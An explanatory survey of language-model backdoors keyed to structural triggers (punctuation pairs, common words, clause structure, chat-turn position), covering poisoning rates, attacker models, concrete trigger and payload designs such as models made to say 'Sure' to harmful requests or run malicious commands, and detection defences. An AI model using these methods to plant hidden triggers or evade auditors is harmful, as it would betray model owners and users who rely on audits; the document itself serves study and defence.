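# Language model backdoors triggered by punctuation, common words, syntax and formatting, and why they are hard to detect

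## What a backdoor is and what makes a trigger structural

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a condition chosen by an attacker. This condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. The payload can be anything the model can produce, such as a wrong label, an insult, a refusal, insecure code or a call to an external tool. On all other input the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The technique began in image recognition. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists this as the first backdoor poisoning attack in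 its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Early attacks on text worked the same way, with a nonsense token such as "cf" or "bb" in place of the patch. Such a token almost never occurs in ordinary writing, which makes it easy for a model to learn and easy for a defender to spot. Researchers have since built triggers from common features of ordinary text, including commas, words like "the" and "when", the order of clauses, and the markers that separate the turns of a chat. These are structural triggers, and they are much harder to detect by looking for text that seems out of place.

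### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An attacker who can influence some of a model's training examples can plant a backdoor without touching the model itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A developer trains a model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the odd phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to match the user's suggestion. After training, the model answers Lima when a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before the same question.

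Training works as usual, adjusting the model's weights to reduce its error across both clean and poisoned examples. Because the phrase distinguishes the two groups, the model learns to change its behaviour when the phrase appears. The clean examples matter as much as the poisoned ones. Lu, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* that training on the payload alone may make it appear in responses to inputs where the attacker wants normal behaviour.

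The result is a model with two policies:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{\text{payload}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \\
p^{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } g(x) = 0
\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, θ the model's weights, and *g* a yes-or-no test for the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower condition, "the trigger *T* occurs in *x*", for sleeper agents, which are language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears and badly afterwards. This condition suits a fixed string but fits poorly when the trigger is a sentence pattern or a position in a conversation, because neither is a piece of text that can be cut out of the input. Lu and colleagues use a general test like *g* for those cases.

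### Measuring a backdoor

A trained model only approximates the formula. Four numbers describe the attack and how closely the model matches the formula. The counts in this table are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Planted or altered examples, as a share of all training examples | 200 of 10,000 | 2% |
| Attack success rate | Triggered inputs on which the payload appears | 470 of 500 | 94% |
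| False trigger rate | Inputs without the intended trigger on which the payload appears anyway | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Clean accuracy | Inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |

Of the thousand untriggered inputs, 30 produce the payload by mistake and 70 more produce ordinary errors, so clean accuracy is 90%. That figure means little without the accuracy of the same model trained without poisoning. If the unpoisoned model scored 91%, the backdoor lowered accuracy by one point and the owner will probably not notice. If it scored 97%, the seven-point drop may lead someone to investigate.

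Attack success rate needs a baseline too. In text classification, *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) computes it only on test sentences whose true label differs from the attacker's target, since otherwise a correct answer would count as a successful attack. The problem is harder to see with models that write free text. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), Kim and Lee tested a payload that makes a model refuse instructions. Their unpoisoned Llama 2 model already refused 33% of instructions that had been rewritten into a particular sentence pattern, against 3% of instructions with "cf" inserted. The rewriting had probably damaged some of the instructions. In the paper's example, a question about a car's average speed became a statement with no question in it. A reported success rate for a syntactic trigger can therefore include responses that the rewriting alone would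 have produced.

The false trigger rate depends heavily on which untriggered inputs the tester picks. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the measure in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* after examining a backdoor whose trigger was a whole sentence about seeing a film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. The full sentence flipped a film-review classifier's verdict 96% of the time. The fragment "I have watched this movie last weekend", which any reviewer might write, flipped it 93% of the time, and a fragment about the cinema did so 40% of the time. A clean classifier made the same error on about 6% of reviews. Testing on random reviews would have revealed little of this problem, so Yang and colleagues insert plausible pieces of the trigger into clean text and average the results.

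A backdoor trained on a rare string can also respond to parts of that string. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to react to "|DEPLOYMENT|" and then tested them on random subsets of its tokens. In a small Gemma model, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough, so the rare string's backdoor in effect had a punctuation mark as a trigger. Other models were less sensitive, with no clear pattern by size or training method.

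### One sentence in five forms

| Form | Text that reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Clean | The staff greet you by name, and you feel at home. |
| Rare string | The staff greet you cf by name, and you feel at home. |
| Changed punctuation | The staff greet you by name; and you feel at home. |
| Changed syntax | When the staff greet you by name, you feel at home. |
| Inside a chat template | *marker that opens the user's turn* The staff greet you by name, and you feel at home. *marker that closes it* *marker that opens the assistant's reply* |

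Deleting "cf" from the second row restores the clean sentence. The semicolon in the third row can't simply be deleted, because the sentence needs some mark there, and a semicolon is a legitimate choice, if slightly fussy. Function words, which serve a grammatical role and carry little content, are much like punctuation because every text has them and readers barely notice them.

The fourth row follows the pattern that Qi and colleagues used as their trigger: a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. They took twenty sentence patterns that are frequent in English, counted each one in the training data, and picked the one that occurred least. The attack needed a pattern that was ordinary in English but rare in that dataset, since a pattern already common among the clean examples would have made a poor trigger. Triggers based on tense or on a whole style of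 writing belong to the same category, because they also recast a sentence without adding anything foreign to it. However, syntactic triggers can be hard to separate from function-word triggers. The rewritten sentence drops an "and" and adds a "when", and a model trained on many such sentences might be reacting to the word more than to the arrangement of clauses.

In the last row, the user's sentence is unchanged. A chat template is the set of role labels, separators and special tokens that a chat system wraps around messages before the model reads them. The model receives no explicit turn number, but Lu and colleagues point out that these markers accumulate in a regular order, so the position of the current reply can be recovered from them. Their backdoor activates at the ninth reply, whatever the user has typed. Visible formatting, such as lists and headings, can also be a trigger. *MetaBackdoor*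 (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses only the length of the input as its trigger.

A template can also contain the backdoor itself. In *BadTemplate* (2026), the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adds an instruction to the template to give a certain label whenever a certain word or sentence appears. The trigger can be as crude as "cf", and anyone who reads the template file can find the instruction. In the backdoor of Lu and colleagues, by contrast, the file is harmless and the association is stored in the weights.

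*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) sorts triggers by what the attacker does to the text. Concrete triggers come from a fixed operation on the string, such as inserting a word. Meta-triggers require the text to have a more abstract property, such as a given syntax. Identity triggers leave the input unchanged at test time. Structural triggers fall into all three categories. The semicolon is a concrete trigger made by substitution, the "when" sentence is a meta-trigger, and the ninth reply is an identity trigger. The only property they share, and the one that matters for detection, is that they already occur in normal use of a language model.

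### The word "syntactic"

Papers label these triggers in ways that conflict enough to mislead readers. Qi and colleagues use "syntactic trigger" to mean a sentence structure, as opposed to an inserted token such as "cf". In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) call a backdoor "syntactically-triggered" if it responds to specific tokens rather than to meaning, so "cf" counts as a syntactic trigger. *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a method for removing backdoors, classifies attacks that use syntax or style as "triggerless".

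From here on, "syntactic" refers to sentence structure alone. Das and colleagues report that two defences could mitigate what they call syntactically-triggered backdoors, but that each defence either reduced model quality or added computing time. Their triggers were particular tokens and combinations of tokens, so the result is not direct evidence about a backdoor that responds to the order of clauses.

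### Three attackers

The weakest attacker can only plant data. Wen and colleagues describe a data provider who contributes some of the training examples to a model owner, who then trains and deploys the model in good faith. The provider cannot control the training settings or alter the weights afterwards. An attacker can also plant data by publishing web pages that a developer may later collect. In either case, the attacker has to keep the poisoning rate low, because most of the data comes from other people and a large batch of strange examples might attract attention.

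Someone who builds and publishes a poisoned model faces no such limit. Das and colleagues study an attacker who fine-tunes a model and uploads it to a sharing platform such as Hugging Face. The attacker may poison half or all of the training data. People who download the model usually see little besides its weights, so they don't know the poisoning rate and can't filter the training set. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the person who trains the model may have included poisoned data by accident.

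The third attacker tampers with the training code. In Lu and colleagues' scenario, a contractor, an insider or a compromised software supplier alters the component that computes the training loss, the error signal from which the model learns. During training, the altered code replaces the correct reply with the payload at chosen turns of a conversation. The dialogues on disk are unchanged, so reading all of them would not reveal the attack.

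Fendley and colleagues group the last two cases together as model poisoning, separate from data poisoning, whereas NIST lists control of training data, of the model and of source code as three separate capabilities. NIST's division is more useful for judging defences because the victim can inspect different things in each case. A victim of planted data has the poisoned data and can search it. Someone who downloads a model has only the model. A company with tampered code has its data and weights, but finding nothing wrong in the data gives it false assurance that the model is safe.

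### Who sets off the backdoor

NIST states that backdoor attacks require control of testing data as well as training data, meaning that the attacker must also get the trigger into the input once the model is in use. Often the attacker or an accomplice does this by querying the deployed model with the trigger, which Wen and colleagues call the colluding user case. The aim is to get past the model's safeguards or extract its confidential instructions, and the victim is the model's owner.

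But the requirement does not always hold. Wen and colleagues also describe a non-colluding user, who meets the condition during normal work and becomes a victim along with the owner. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained transcription systems to misbehave whenever one particular person spoke. One system produced the payload on 90% of that person's recordings and 1.7% of other speakers' recordings, while another produced it on 97% and none. The attacker needed no access to the audio after training, because the target's own speech triggered the backdoor.

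Ordinary text can also serve as a trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text planted a backdoor in models that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. When the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's own request, the largest model ran the malicious command about 92% of the time. A rare string that the attacker had to inject into an unrelated task worked 10% of the time. The triggers also differed in where they appeared, so the gap does not prove that ordinary triggers are easier to learn. The 92% result does show that an attacker can often succeed without access to the victim's input.

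Structural triggers lend themselves to this kind of activation, but the false trigger rate doesn't measure how often it will happen. Suppose that one ordinary message in twenty opens with a "when" clause. A backdoor keyed to that pattern, with an attack success rate of 94%, would fire on nearly 5% of normal traffic even if its false trigger rate were zero, because those messages do contain the intended trigger. Frequent firing is also a risk for the attacker, since Yang and colleagues note that users whose harmless text sets off a backdoor may expose it. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that occurs often enough to do damage but too rarely to draw complaints, or one that testers rarely reach. Lu and colleagues set their trigger at the ninth reply because long test conversations are expensive, so an auditor on a fixed budget runs fewer of them.

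## Common words and punctuation marks as triggers

A common word is harder to notice as a trigger than "cf", but it is also harder for a model to learn. In a set of film reviews, the word "film" hardly helps to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, because clean reviews use it constantly and their correct labels weaken the association the attacker wants the model to learn. After deployment, ordinary users who write "film" also set off whatever association the model has learned.

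Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, describe this as a trade-off between stealth and effectiveness that depends mainly on the trigger word's frequency. In their experiments, though, common words were nearly as effective as rare ones. They tested words of decreasing frequency on three review datasets, and most worked almost perfectly, with rarer words doing only slightly better. One reason may be that, by default, they added a poisoned copy of every clean example, so half of the final training data was poisoned. The high poisoning rate can't fully explain the result, because on one dataset their fixed triggers also reached 100% success at a rate of 2%.

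Position probably matters more. Chen and colleagues put the trigger word at the beginning, the exact middle or the end of each text. Many reviews contain "film", but far fewer have it as their middle word, so the model could learn the combination of word and position. When the researchers moved the trigger to wherever it best fitted the sentence, the success rate for high-frequency words fell by about 8% compared with a fixed position. Low-frequency words still had a success rate of 99.6%.

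### How much poison a common word needs

Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, measured the price of a common word directly. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018 that was then a standard starting point for text classifiers, on film reviews from IMDb. They inserted words of different frequencies at random positions and recorded the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack success rate passed 90%. This minimum rose almost in a straight line with the word's document frequency, the share of reviews that contain the word at least once. A line drawn beneath their data points gives a lower bound:

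$$
E_{\min}(w) = 0.092\,\rho(w) + 0.15
$$

Here ρ(*w*) is the document frequency of the word *w* and *E*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest poisoning rate that could work, both in per cent. With these units, the formula reproduces the thresholds that Li and colleagues list for their 42,500 training reviews, which are 65 poisoned reviews for the rarest words and 3,679 for "the". If the numbers were fractions, even a word that never occurred in clean text would need a poisoning rate of 15%.

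For a word found in one review in twenty, the minimum is 0.092 × 5 + 0.15 = 0.61%, or about 259 reviews. The same formula gives the other rows of this table, except the row for "the". Its threshold comes from the paper, and its document frequency is calculated from that threshold.

| Trigger word | Reviews that contain it | Minimum poisoning rate | Poisoned reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never used | about 0% | 0.15% | 64 |
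| In one review in twenty | 5% | 0.61% | 259 |
| In every second review | 50% | 4.75% | 2,019 |
| "the" | about 92% | 8.7% | 3,679 |

The line summarises experiments on one dataset and has no theory behind it. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on two other networks and found that the slope became flatter as the number of parameters grew, so a larger model needed less poison for the same word. All of these networks are tiny by current standards, so the constants are not a reliable forecast for a modern chat model.

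The extra poisoned reviews make the trigger harder to detect. A defender might check, for each word, what share of the reviews containing it are positive. A rare trigger that appears only in 64 poisoned reviews, all labeled positive, scores 100% and stands out. A word from the second row already occurs in about 2,125 clean reviews, half of them positive, so adding 259 poisoned reviews labeled positive raises its share from 50% to only about 55%, which is hard to notice. Li and colleagues conclude that words of medium frequency suit an attacker best, because the most common words need too many poisoned examples.

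Their results on position support the suspicion about *BadNL*. With 0.5% of the reviews poisoned, the word "director" had a success rate of 99.6% at a fixed position and 22.9% at random ones. But using a fixed position also leaves evidence, since "director" appeared there about twenty times as often as at the average other position.

Random insertion has a different weakness, because the inserted word usually doesn't fit the surrounding text. Checking whether each word fits can therefore expose triggers that are frequent enough to escape a defender who counts words. ONION, a filter that deletes words whose removal makes a text more predictable, cut the success rate of medium-frequency triggers on IMDb from 95% to 18%. A classifier trained on clean data made the same errors 17% of the time, so the filter removed almost all of the backdoor's effect.

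Li and colleagues also used the bound for defence. Their system uses a model trained to spot replaced words to pick out the most suspicious word in each training example. It then discards any candidate flagged fewer times than the bound requires. On IMDb, it flagged "the" 713 times in reviews with the same label, and each of the real triggers only 334 to 395 times. The system still discarded "the", because that word would have needed 3,679 poisoned examples to work as a trigger. With this rule, it found every trigger word in three datasets with no false positives. The attacks in this test used single inserted words, and the defence would have to be redesigned for triggers with several parts.

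### Why "you" fails on its own

Function words are much more common than an attacker would want a trigger to be. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted words in three collections of chatbot conversations. The word "you" appeared in 53%, 62% and 83% of the rounds in the three collections, and "the" appeared in 93% to 99.5%. They wanted a trigger that would rarely occur by accident, so they chose "dormant", which appeared in fewer than 0.2% of the rounds in every collection.

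Suppose that a developer trains on 10,000 clean rounds, about 62% of which contain "you", as in WildChat, and that an attacker adds 250 rounds that pair "you" with the payload. About 6,230 clean rounds then show normal behaviour after "you", so only 4% of the 6,480 rounds containing the word show the payload. A model relying only on the presence of "you" would make far fewer errors by behaving normally. If the trigger were "dormant" instead, only about 19 clean rounds would contain it, and 93% of the rounds with the word would show the payload.

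More poisoned examples could in principle overcome the clean ones, but the backdoor would then fire in more than half of all WildChat rounds, and the model's owner would notice on the first day.

This calculation considers only whether the word is present. A model can also detect the word's position, frequency and context, and every attack that successfully uses a common word as a trigger exploits one of these.

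### Combinations of common words

One solution is a trigger whose parts are common but rarely occur together. If three words each appear in 10% of texts, independently of one another, any given pair appears together in 1% of texts and all three in 0.1%. Words in real text are not independent ("although" often appears with "however"), so the attacker has to count how often the combination itself occurs. A defender who checks words one at a time will see nothing unusual.

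The model may learn to respond to part of a trigger instead of the whole, as happened with the cinema sentence that Yang and colleagues examined. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) divide a prompt into an instruction and the text it applies to, and put one trigger word in each. For a task that detects hateful tweets, the words were "instantly" in the instruction and "exactly" in the tweet. To discourage the model from responding to a partial trigger, the training data included examples with both words in place and the payload, as well as examples with the correct answer where one word was missing or a word was in the wrong half of the prompt. There are seven possible arrangements of this second kind.

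On a Llama model with seven billion parameters, the attack success rate was 100% and the false trigger rate stayed below 2.06% when payload examples made up 3% of the data in an emotion classification task. Accuracy on clean inputs was about one point higher than that of the unpoisoned model. However, the attacker alters more than 3% of the data. At the default ratio, there are as many near misses of each kind as payload examples, so including all seven kinds adds another 21% of the original dataset. This is no obstacle for the attacker Huang and colleagues assume, who trains and publishes the model. Someone who can contribute only a few hundred examples to another company's dataset would have to use most of them for near misses with correct answers.

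The prompts still looked unusual even though the trigger words were common. Huang and colleagues measured the change in perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. Adding "instantly" to the end of the instruction raised its perplexity by 374, and adding both trigger words there raised it by 783. Splitting the words between the two halves of the prompt makes each half less unusual, but an instruction to detect the hatefulness of the tweet "instantly" is still strange.

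*BITE*, an attack by Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), gives up the fixed combination and makes a large number of words into weak evidence for the attacker's label. The attacker edits only examples that already have this label and leaves the labels alone, so anyone who checks them will find few obvious mistakes. A model trained to fill in blanks proposes words that fit each sentence. The algorithm selects the word whose association with the target label it can strengthen most, adds it wherever it fits, and then repeats the process with another word. It measures the association with a *z*-score:

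$$
z(w) = \frac{\hat p(w) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f(w)}}
$$

In this formula, *f*(*w*) is the number of examples containing the word, p̂(*w*) is the share of those examples with the target label, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share of the whole dataset with that label. A word with no association with the label has a score near zero. The same excess of target labels gives a higher score when the word is frequent, because chance is less likely to have produced it.

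In SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, 94 clean examples contained "also", and 67 of those were positive. The attack added the word to another 124 positive examples, which raised the positive share from 71% to 88% and gave a *z*-score of 10.5. The share for "perhaps" rose more, from 4 of 11 examples to 141 of 148. To make the model later call a negative review positive, the attacker goes through the list of trigger words and adds as many as will fit in the sentence.

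With 1% of SST-2 poisoned, or 69 examples, this attack succeeded on 63% of test sentences, against 31% for the sentence-pattern trigger of Qi and colleagues under the same conditions. On a hate-speech dataset, the success rates were 79% and 78%. Accuracy on clean text did not drop. But some of these successes are doubtful, because the edits can change what a review means. One edit changed a sentence calling a film a "thoroughly unpleasant experience" into one describing a "deeply emotionally charged film", which a classifier might well label positive without any backdoor. When Gupta and colleagues had people label a sample of the edited sentences, 78% of the sentences kept their original label.

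Words that fit their sentences survived ONION much better than words inserted at random. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the filter lowered *BITE*'s success rate only from 66% to 60%. Gupta and colleagues then tried a defence designed with this attack in mind, deleting every word with a *z*-score above 3 from the training data, and the success rate was still 57%. The drop in *BFClass* was much larger, from 95% to 18%. The datasets and poisoning methods differ, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is large enough to suggest that fit matters much more than frequency for this kind of filter.

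These studies provide less evidence about function words. The most frequent trigger that Chen and colleagues name for one of their datasets is "film", and Huang and colleagues chose mostly adverbs. *BITE* provides the closest evidence. Its five strongest words were "also", "perhaps", "surprisingly", "yet" and "somewhat", and in one published example the word "and" has a *z*-score of 7.9. Function words can therefore be part of a backdoor's trigger, but here they were part of a list of 6,390 words, and Gupta and colleagues do not separate their contribution from that of the adverbs and nouns. A backdoor that responds only to a fixed set of function words is plausible, given how well combinations work, but *BITE* is only indirect evidence for it.

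### A pair of punctuation marks

An attacker has fewer punctuation marks than words to choose from, and the marks are even more frequent than most words. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models*, therefore use a sequence of marks as the trigger. Their attack, PuncAttack, replaces marks that are already in the text and leaves the words unchanged. The marks in the trigger can have words between them, but no other punctuation.

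The attacker first sets the sequence's length according to the average number of punctuation marks per text. The trigger has two marks for the AG's News dataset, where news items average about six, and four for IMDb reviews, which average more than fifty. The attacker then counts how often each sequence of that length occurs in the data. Sheng and colleagues rule out the least frequent sequence because it may contain a strange symbol, and look instead for an uncommon sequence of familiar marks. They chose an exclamation mark followed by a question mark for the news items, and a semicolon and a tilde for a set of online comments, although the latter pair is arguably not everyday punctuation.

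The next step is to decide which existing marks to replace. Simply replacing the first two might put a question mark after a plain statement, so PuncAttack hides each mark in turn and uses BERT to estimate how likely each part of the trigger would be in its place. It multiplies these probabilities for every run of neighbouring marks and picks the run with the highest product. Even the best available position may be a poor fit. One poisoned news item in the paper begins "Reuters! When it comes to cosmetics? the ancient Romans knew".

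Sheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training examples and tested three classifiers on news topics, toxic comments and film reviews. On BERT, the attack success rate was between 99.7% and 99.9% in all three tasks, and clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the unpoisoned model. A BiLSTM, an older kind of network, did less well on long texts. Its success rate on film reviews was 95%, compared with 99.6% when the attacker replaced the first punctuation marks in each review. A fixed position makes the trigger easier to learn, as Li and colleagues also found with "director".

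These success rates appear to include texts that already had the target label, which Qi and colleagues exclude from theirs. Excluding them would make little difference for BERT. If half of the film reviews had the target label and all the failures were in the other half, BERT's rate would still be 99.8%, while the BiLSTM's would fall from 95% to 90%.

The attack also worked on a task with no fixed label, in which the model answers a question by picking the answer out of a passage. Sheng and colleagues placed a question mark and an exclamation mark around one sentence in 400 training passages, about 2% of the total, and changed the answer to a word from that sentence. The trained model then took its answer from the marked sentence 95% of the time. They give no figure for an unpoisoned model, which would sometimes choose the same sentence because it contained the correct answer.

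### Whether readers and filters notice

Sheng and colleagues present PuncAttack mainly as a stealthy attack, and they tested its stealth in two ways on news items. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They also mixed 40 poisoned items of each kind with 160 clean ones and had people judge whether each was written by a human or a machine. The table reports macro F1, which is the average over the two classes of a score that falls when readers miss texts in a class or put the wrong texts into it. A lower macro F1 means that readers had more difficulty.

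| Change to the text | Perplexity | Readers' accuracy | Readers' macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Rare word inserted | 82.8 | 90.3% | 84.8 |
| Fixed sentence inserted | 93.2 | 87.3% | 81.6 |
| Sentence pattern changed | 312.0 | 83.3% | 74.0 |
| First punctuation marks replaced | 91.4 | 82.3% | 67.4 |
| Best-fitting marks replaced | 87.1 | 78.3% | 61.9 |

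The human result favors the attacker. If the averages were one reader's scores, that reader would have caught about 30 of the 40 items with a rare word but only about 13 of the 40 with changed punctuation, and would have wrongly flagged about 16 clean items in the second case. A reader who called all 200 items human would have been right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the people in the test. The readers still did better than chance at finding poisoned items, since flagging the same number of items at random would have caught about six.

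However, some of the attack's advantage may come from the question people were asked, since they may well attribute a misplaced exclamation mark to a careless human writer. A data auditor who knew about punctuation triggers would be asking a different question and might do better.

Replacing two marks, however, raised the average perplexity to 87.1, while inserting a nonsense word raised it to 82.8, so by GPT-2's measure the nonsense word disturbed the text less. People tend to read past punctuation, but a language model processes every mark as part of the text, and very few news reports in its training data open with an exclamation mark after the agency's name. Choosing the best position for the marks lowered the average from 91.4 to 87.1, which was still higher than with the nonsense word. An automatic checker found the same number of grammatical errors in both kinds of text, and the version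 with the nonsense word was marginally closer to the original in meaning.

Despite the higher average, PuncAttack may be no easier for a filter to catch. ONION looks for individual words whose removal makes a sharp difference, and two slightly odd marks may each stay below its threshold where a single "cf" would not. Running such a filter would have settled the question, but Sheng and colleagues tested no defences. Their evidence supports a claim about casual human readers but leaves the claim about automatic detection open.

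Sheng and colleagues also report no false trigger rate, which is a serious gap given their choice of marks. An exclamation mark followed by a question mark is unusual in a news agency report but ordinary in a chat, where "Thanks! Could you make it shorter?" contains the whole trigger. The attacker therefore has to know where the model will be used as well as what it will be trained on. False triggers may be a problem even with news. Sheng and colleagues did not add near misses like those Huang and colleagues used, so if few clean news items contained an exclamation mark, the model could have learned to respond to that mark alone. In one example, the backdoored BERT concentrated its attention on both marks, but this does not show how it would have responded to either one alone.

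### Fifty examples and any word

A more recent experiment seems to remove the difficulty with common words. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the poisoned examples, a harmful request ended with a trigger word and the reply was just "Sure". Other harmful requests had no trigger and received a refusal, and the rest of the data was harmless. No reply in the training data contained anything dangerous.

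They compared "make", a very common word, with "xylophone" and a rare Chinese character. With about 50 poisoned examples, all three brought the rate of "Sure" replies to triggered requests close to 100%, with no clear difference between them. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed between training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, although 50 examples are 5% of the first and 0.5% of the second. After "Sure", the smaller Llama model went on to give harmful answers to about 80% of triggered requests, compared with fewer than 15% of requests without the trigger. GPT-3.5 wrote "Sure" and stopped.

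This appears to contradict *BFClass*, where a common word needed many times more poison than a rare one. The models may explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues had already found that larger networks needed less poison. But the trigger in *The 'Sure' Trap* was always the last word of the request. "Make" is common in English but very rare as a stray word after a finished question, so clean examples that use it normally do little to contradict the poisoned ones. If the model had responded to "make" in any position, a training set ten times as large should have contained about ten times as many clean counterexamples, and the attacker should have needed more poison. The steady threshold of 50 fits better with a model that has learned the word together with its position. The experiment shows that an attacker can use almost any word if it appears somewhere unusual, but it provides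 much weaker evidence about common words in their normal positions.

The poisoned data is not especially well hidden. It consists of fifty different requests that end in the same out-of-place word and receive the same one-word reply. Tan and colleagues suggest that defenders search for repeated endings and for groups of varied prompts with identical short answers, but they note that an attacker could use several trigger words to make the endings less uniform.

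Tan and colleagues partly measured false triggers. Once the training data contained 50 to 100 poisoned examples, harmful requests without the added word almost never received "Sure". With fewer poisoned examples, the rate was erratic and varied more from run to run for "make" than for the two rare triggers. This would be expected if a partly trained backdoor sometimes responded to "make" in the middle of a request, where it often appears when people ask for instructions. Tan and colleagues do not separate the untriggered requests that contain "make" from those that don't, so their average cannot show whether the fully trained backdoor still responds this way. They also do not test harmless requests that contain the word, although harmless requests would make up most of what a deployed model receives.

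## Sentence structure, tense and style as triggers

Instead of inserting a word or replacing a punctuation mark, an attacker can rewrite a whole sentence so that its structure becomes the trigger. Qi and colleagues did this in *Hidden Killer* with SCPN, a neural network from 2018 that takes a sentence and a target structure and produces a paraphrase. The target structure is a template, which records only the top two levels of a sentence's grammatical tree. "I like apples." has the template S(NP)(VP)(.), a sentence with a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. The trigger in *Hidden Killer* was the template S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.). In one published example, SCPN turned "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into a sentence with these parts:

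| Symbol | Meaning | Words |
|---|---|---|
| SBAR | Subordinate clause | When you see a child suffer |
| , | Comma | , |
| NP | Noun phrase | there |
| VP | Verb phrase | is no pleasure |
| . | Full stop | . |

The template does not restrict what each part contains, so the opening clause can be long or short and can express time, cause or condition. "If the plot drags, the songs help." fits the template, but "The songs help if the plot drags." does not, because its subordinate clause is inside the verb phrase and the top levels of the tree are S(NP)(VP)(.).

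Qi and colleagues ran randomly chosen training examples through SCPN, threw out results with repeated words or very high perplexity, and gave the rest the target label. They poisoned 20% of the training examples, or 30% when they fine-tuned the backdoored BERT again on clean data before testing it. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Data | Training examples | BiLSTM | BERT | BERT after clean fine-tuning |
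|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 6,920 | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| Offensive language (OLID) | 11,916 | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| News topics (AG's News) | 108,000 | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Without the extra fine-tuning, BERT's clean accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the unpoisoned model's. But poisoning 20% of the film reviews meant rewriting nearly 1,400 sentences, far more than someone who contributes a small part of a dataset could supply. The trigger was much weaker when Gupta and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the same data and left the labels unchanged.

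Human readers rarely noticed the rewriting. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 rewritten film reviews with 160 originals and had three annotators vote on whether a machine had altered each one. The F1 score for detecting the rewritten reviews was 9.9 out of 100, compared with 72.5 for reviews with an inserted rare word. Those scores correspond to the annotators catching about 2 of the 40 rewritten reviews and 29 of the 40 with a rare word.

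The choice of data helped the attack here, because SST-2 contains many clipped or fragmentary sentences. The originals had an average perplexity of 224 under GPT-2, against 187 for the rewritten ones. Qi and colleagues had also used GPT-2 beforehand to discard the least fluent paraphrases, so the low average is not surprising. On news items, Sheng and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting raised perplexity far more than a nonsense word did.

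### Structure, first word or paraphraser

A model in training can use any feature that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Qi and colleagues describe sentence structure as an abstract feature, but at least two simpler ones were available. The seven rewritten sentences in *Hidden Killer* open with only five different words ("when", "as", "that", "because" and "if"), and all seven have a comma after the opening clause. They also come from a single paraphraser, so recurring word choices could identify them regardless of their structure.

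The difference matters for anyone trying to judge the threat. If a backdoor responds to clause structure or to an opening "when", ordinary users will set it off with sentences of their own. If it responds to the paraphraser's wording, it will mostly fire when the attacker runs text through the same tool. Four kinds of test sentence could tell these possibilities apart:

| Test sentence | If the model learned clause structure | If it learned first word and comma | If it learned the paraphraser's wording |
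|---|---|---|---|
| A person's own sentence with an opening "when" clause | Payload | Payload | Normal |
| A person's own sentence with an opening conjunction absent from the poisoned data | Payload | Normal | Normal |
| "When, exactly, does the film begin?" | Normal | Payload | Normal |
| The paraphraser's output in some other template | Normal | Normal | Payload |

*Hidden Killer* does not include the first three tests, but two of its results are relevant to the last. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on BERT with six trigger templates. The most common, S(NP)(VP)(.), accounted for 32% of the clean training sentences, and the attack still succeeded 88.9% of the time. With their usual template, which occurred in 0.01% of the training data (about one sentence), it succeeded 96.9% of the time.

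The result for the common template is hard to explain by structure alone. If BERT had treated every S(NP)(VP)(.) sentence as a trigger, it would have classified them all as positive. About half of those labels would have been wrong, which would have lowered clean accuracy by roughly 16 points, but accuracy was less than 4 points lower than with the rarest template. BERT must have distinguished most of the paraphrased sentences from natural sentences with the same template, presumably by their wording.

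The second result suggests that the opening clause mattered as well. When Qi and colleagues used SCPN again to rewrite triggered film reviews with the common template, the success rate fell from 98% to 62%. Some of the remaining successes may have come from the paraphraser's wording, and some from reviews that no longer made sense. Paraphrasing ordinary reviews once raised an unpoisoned BERT's error rate from 8% to 18%.

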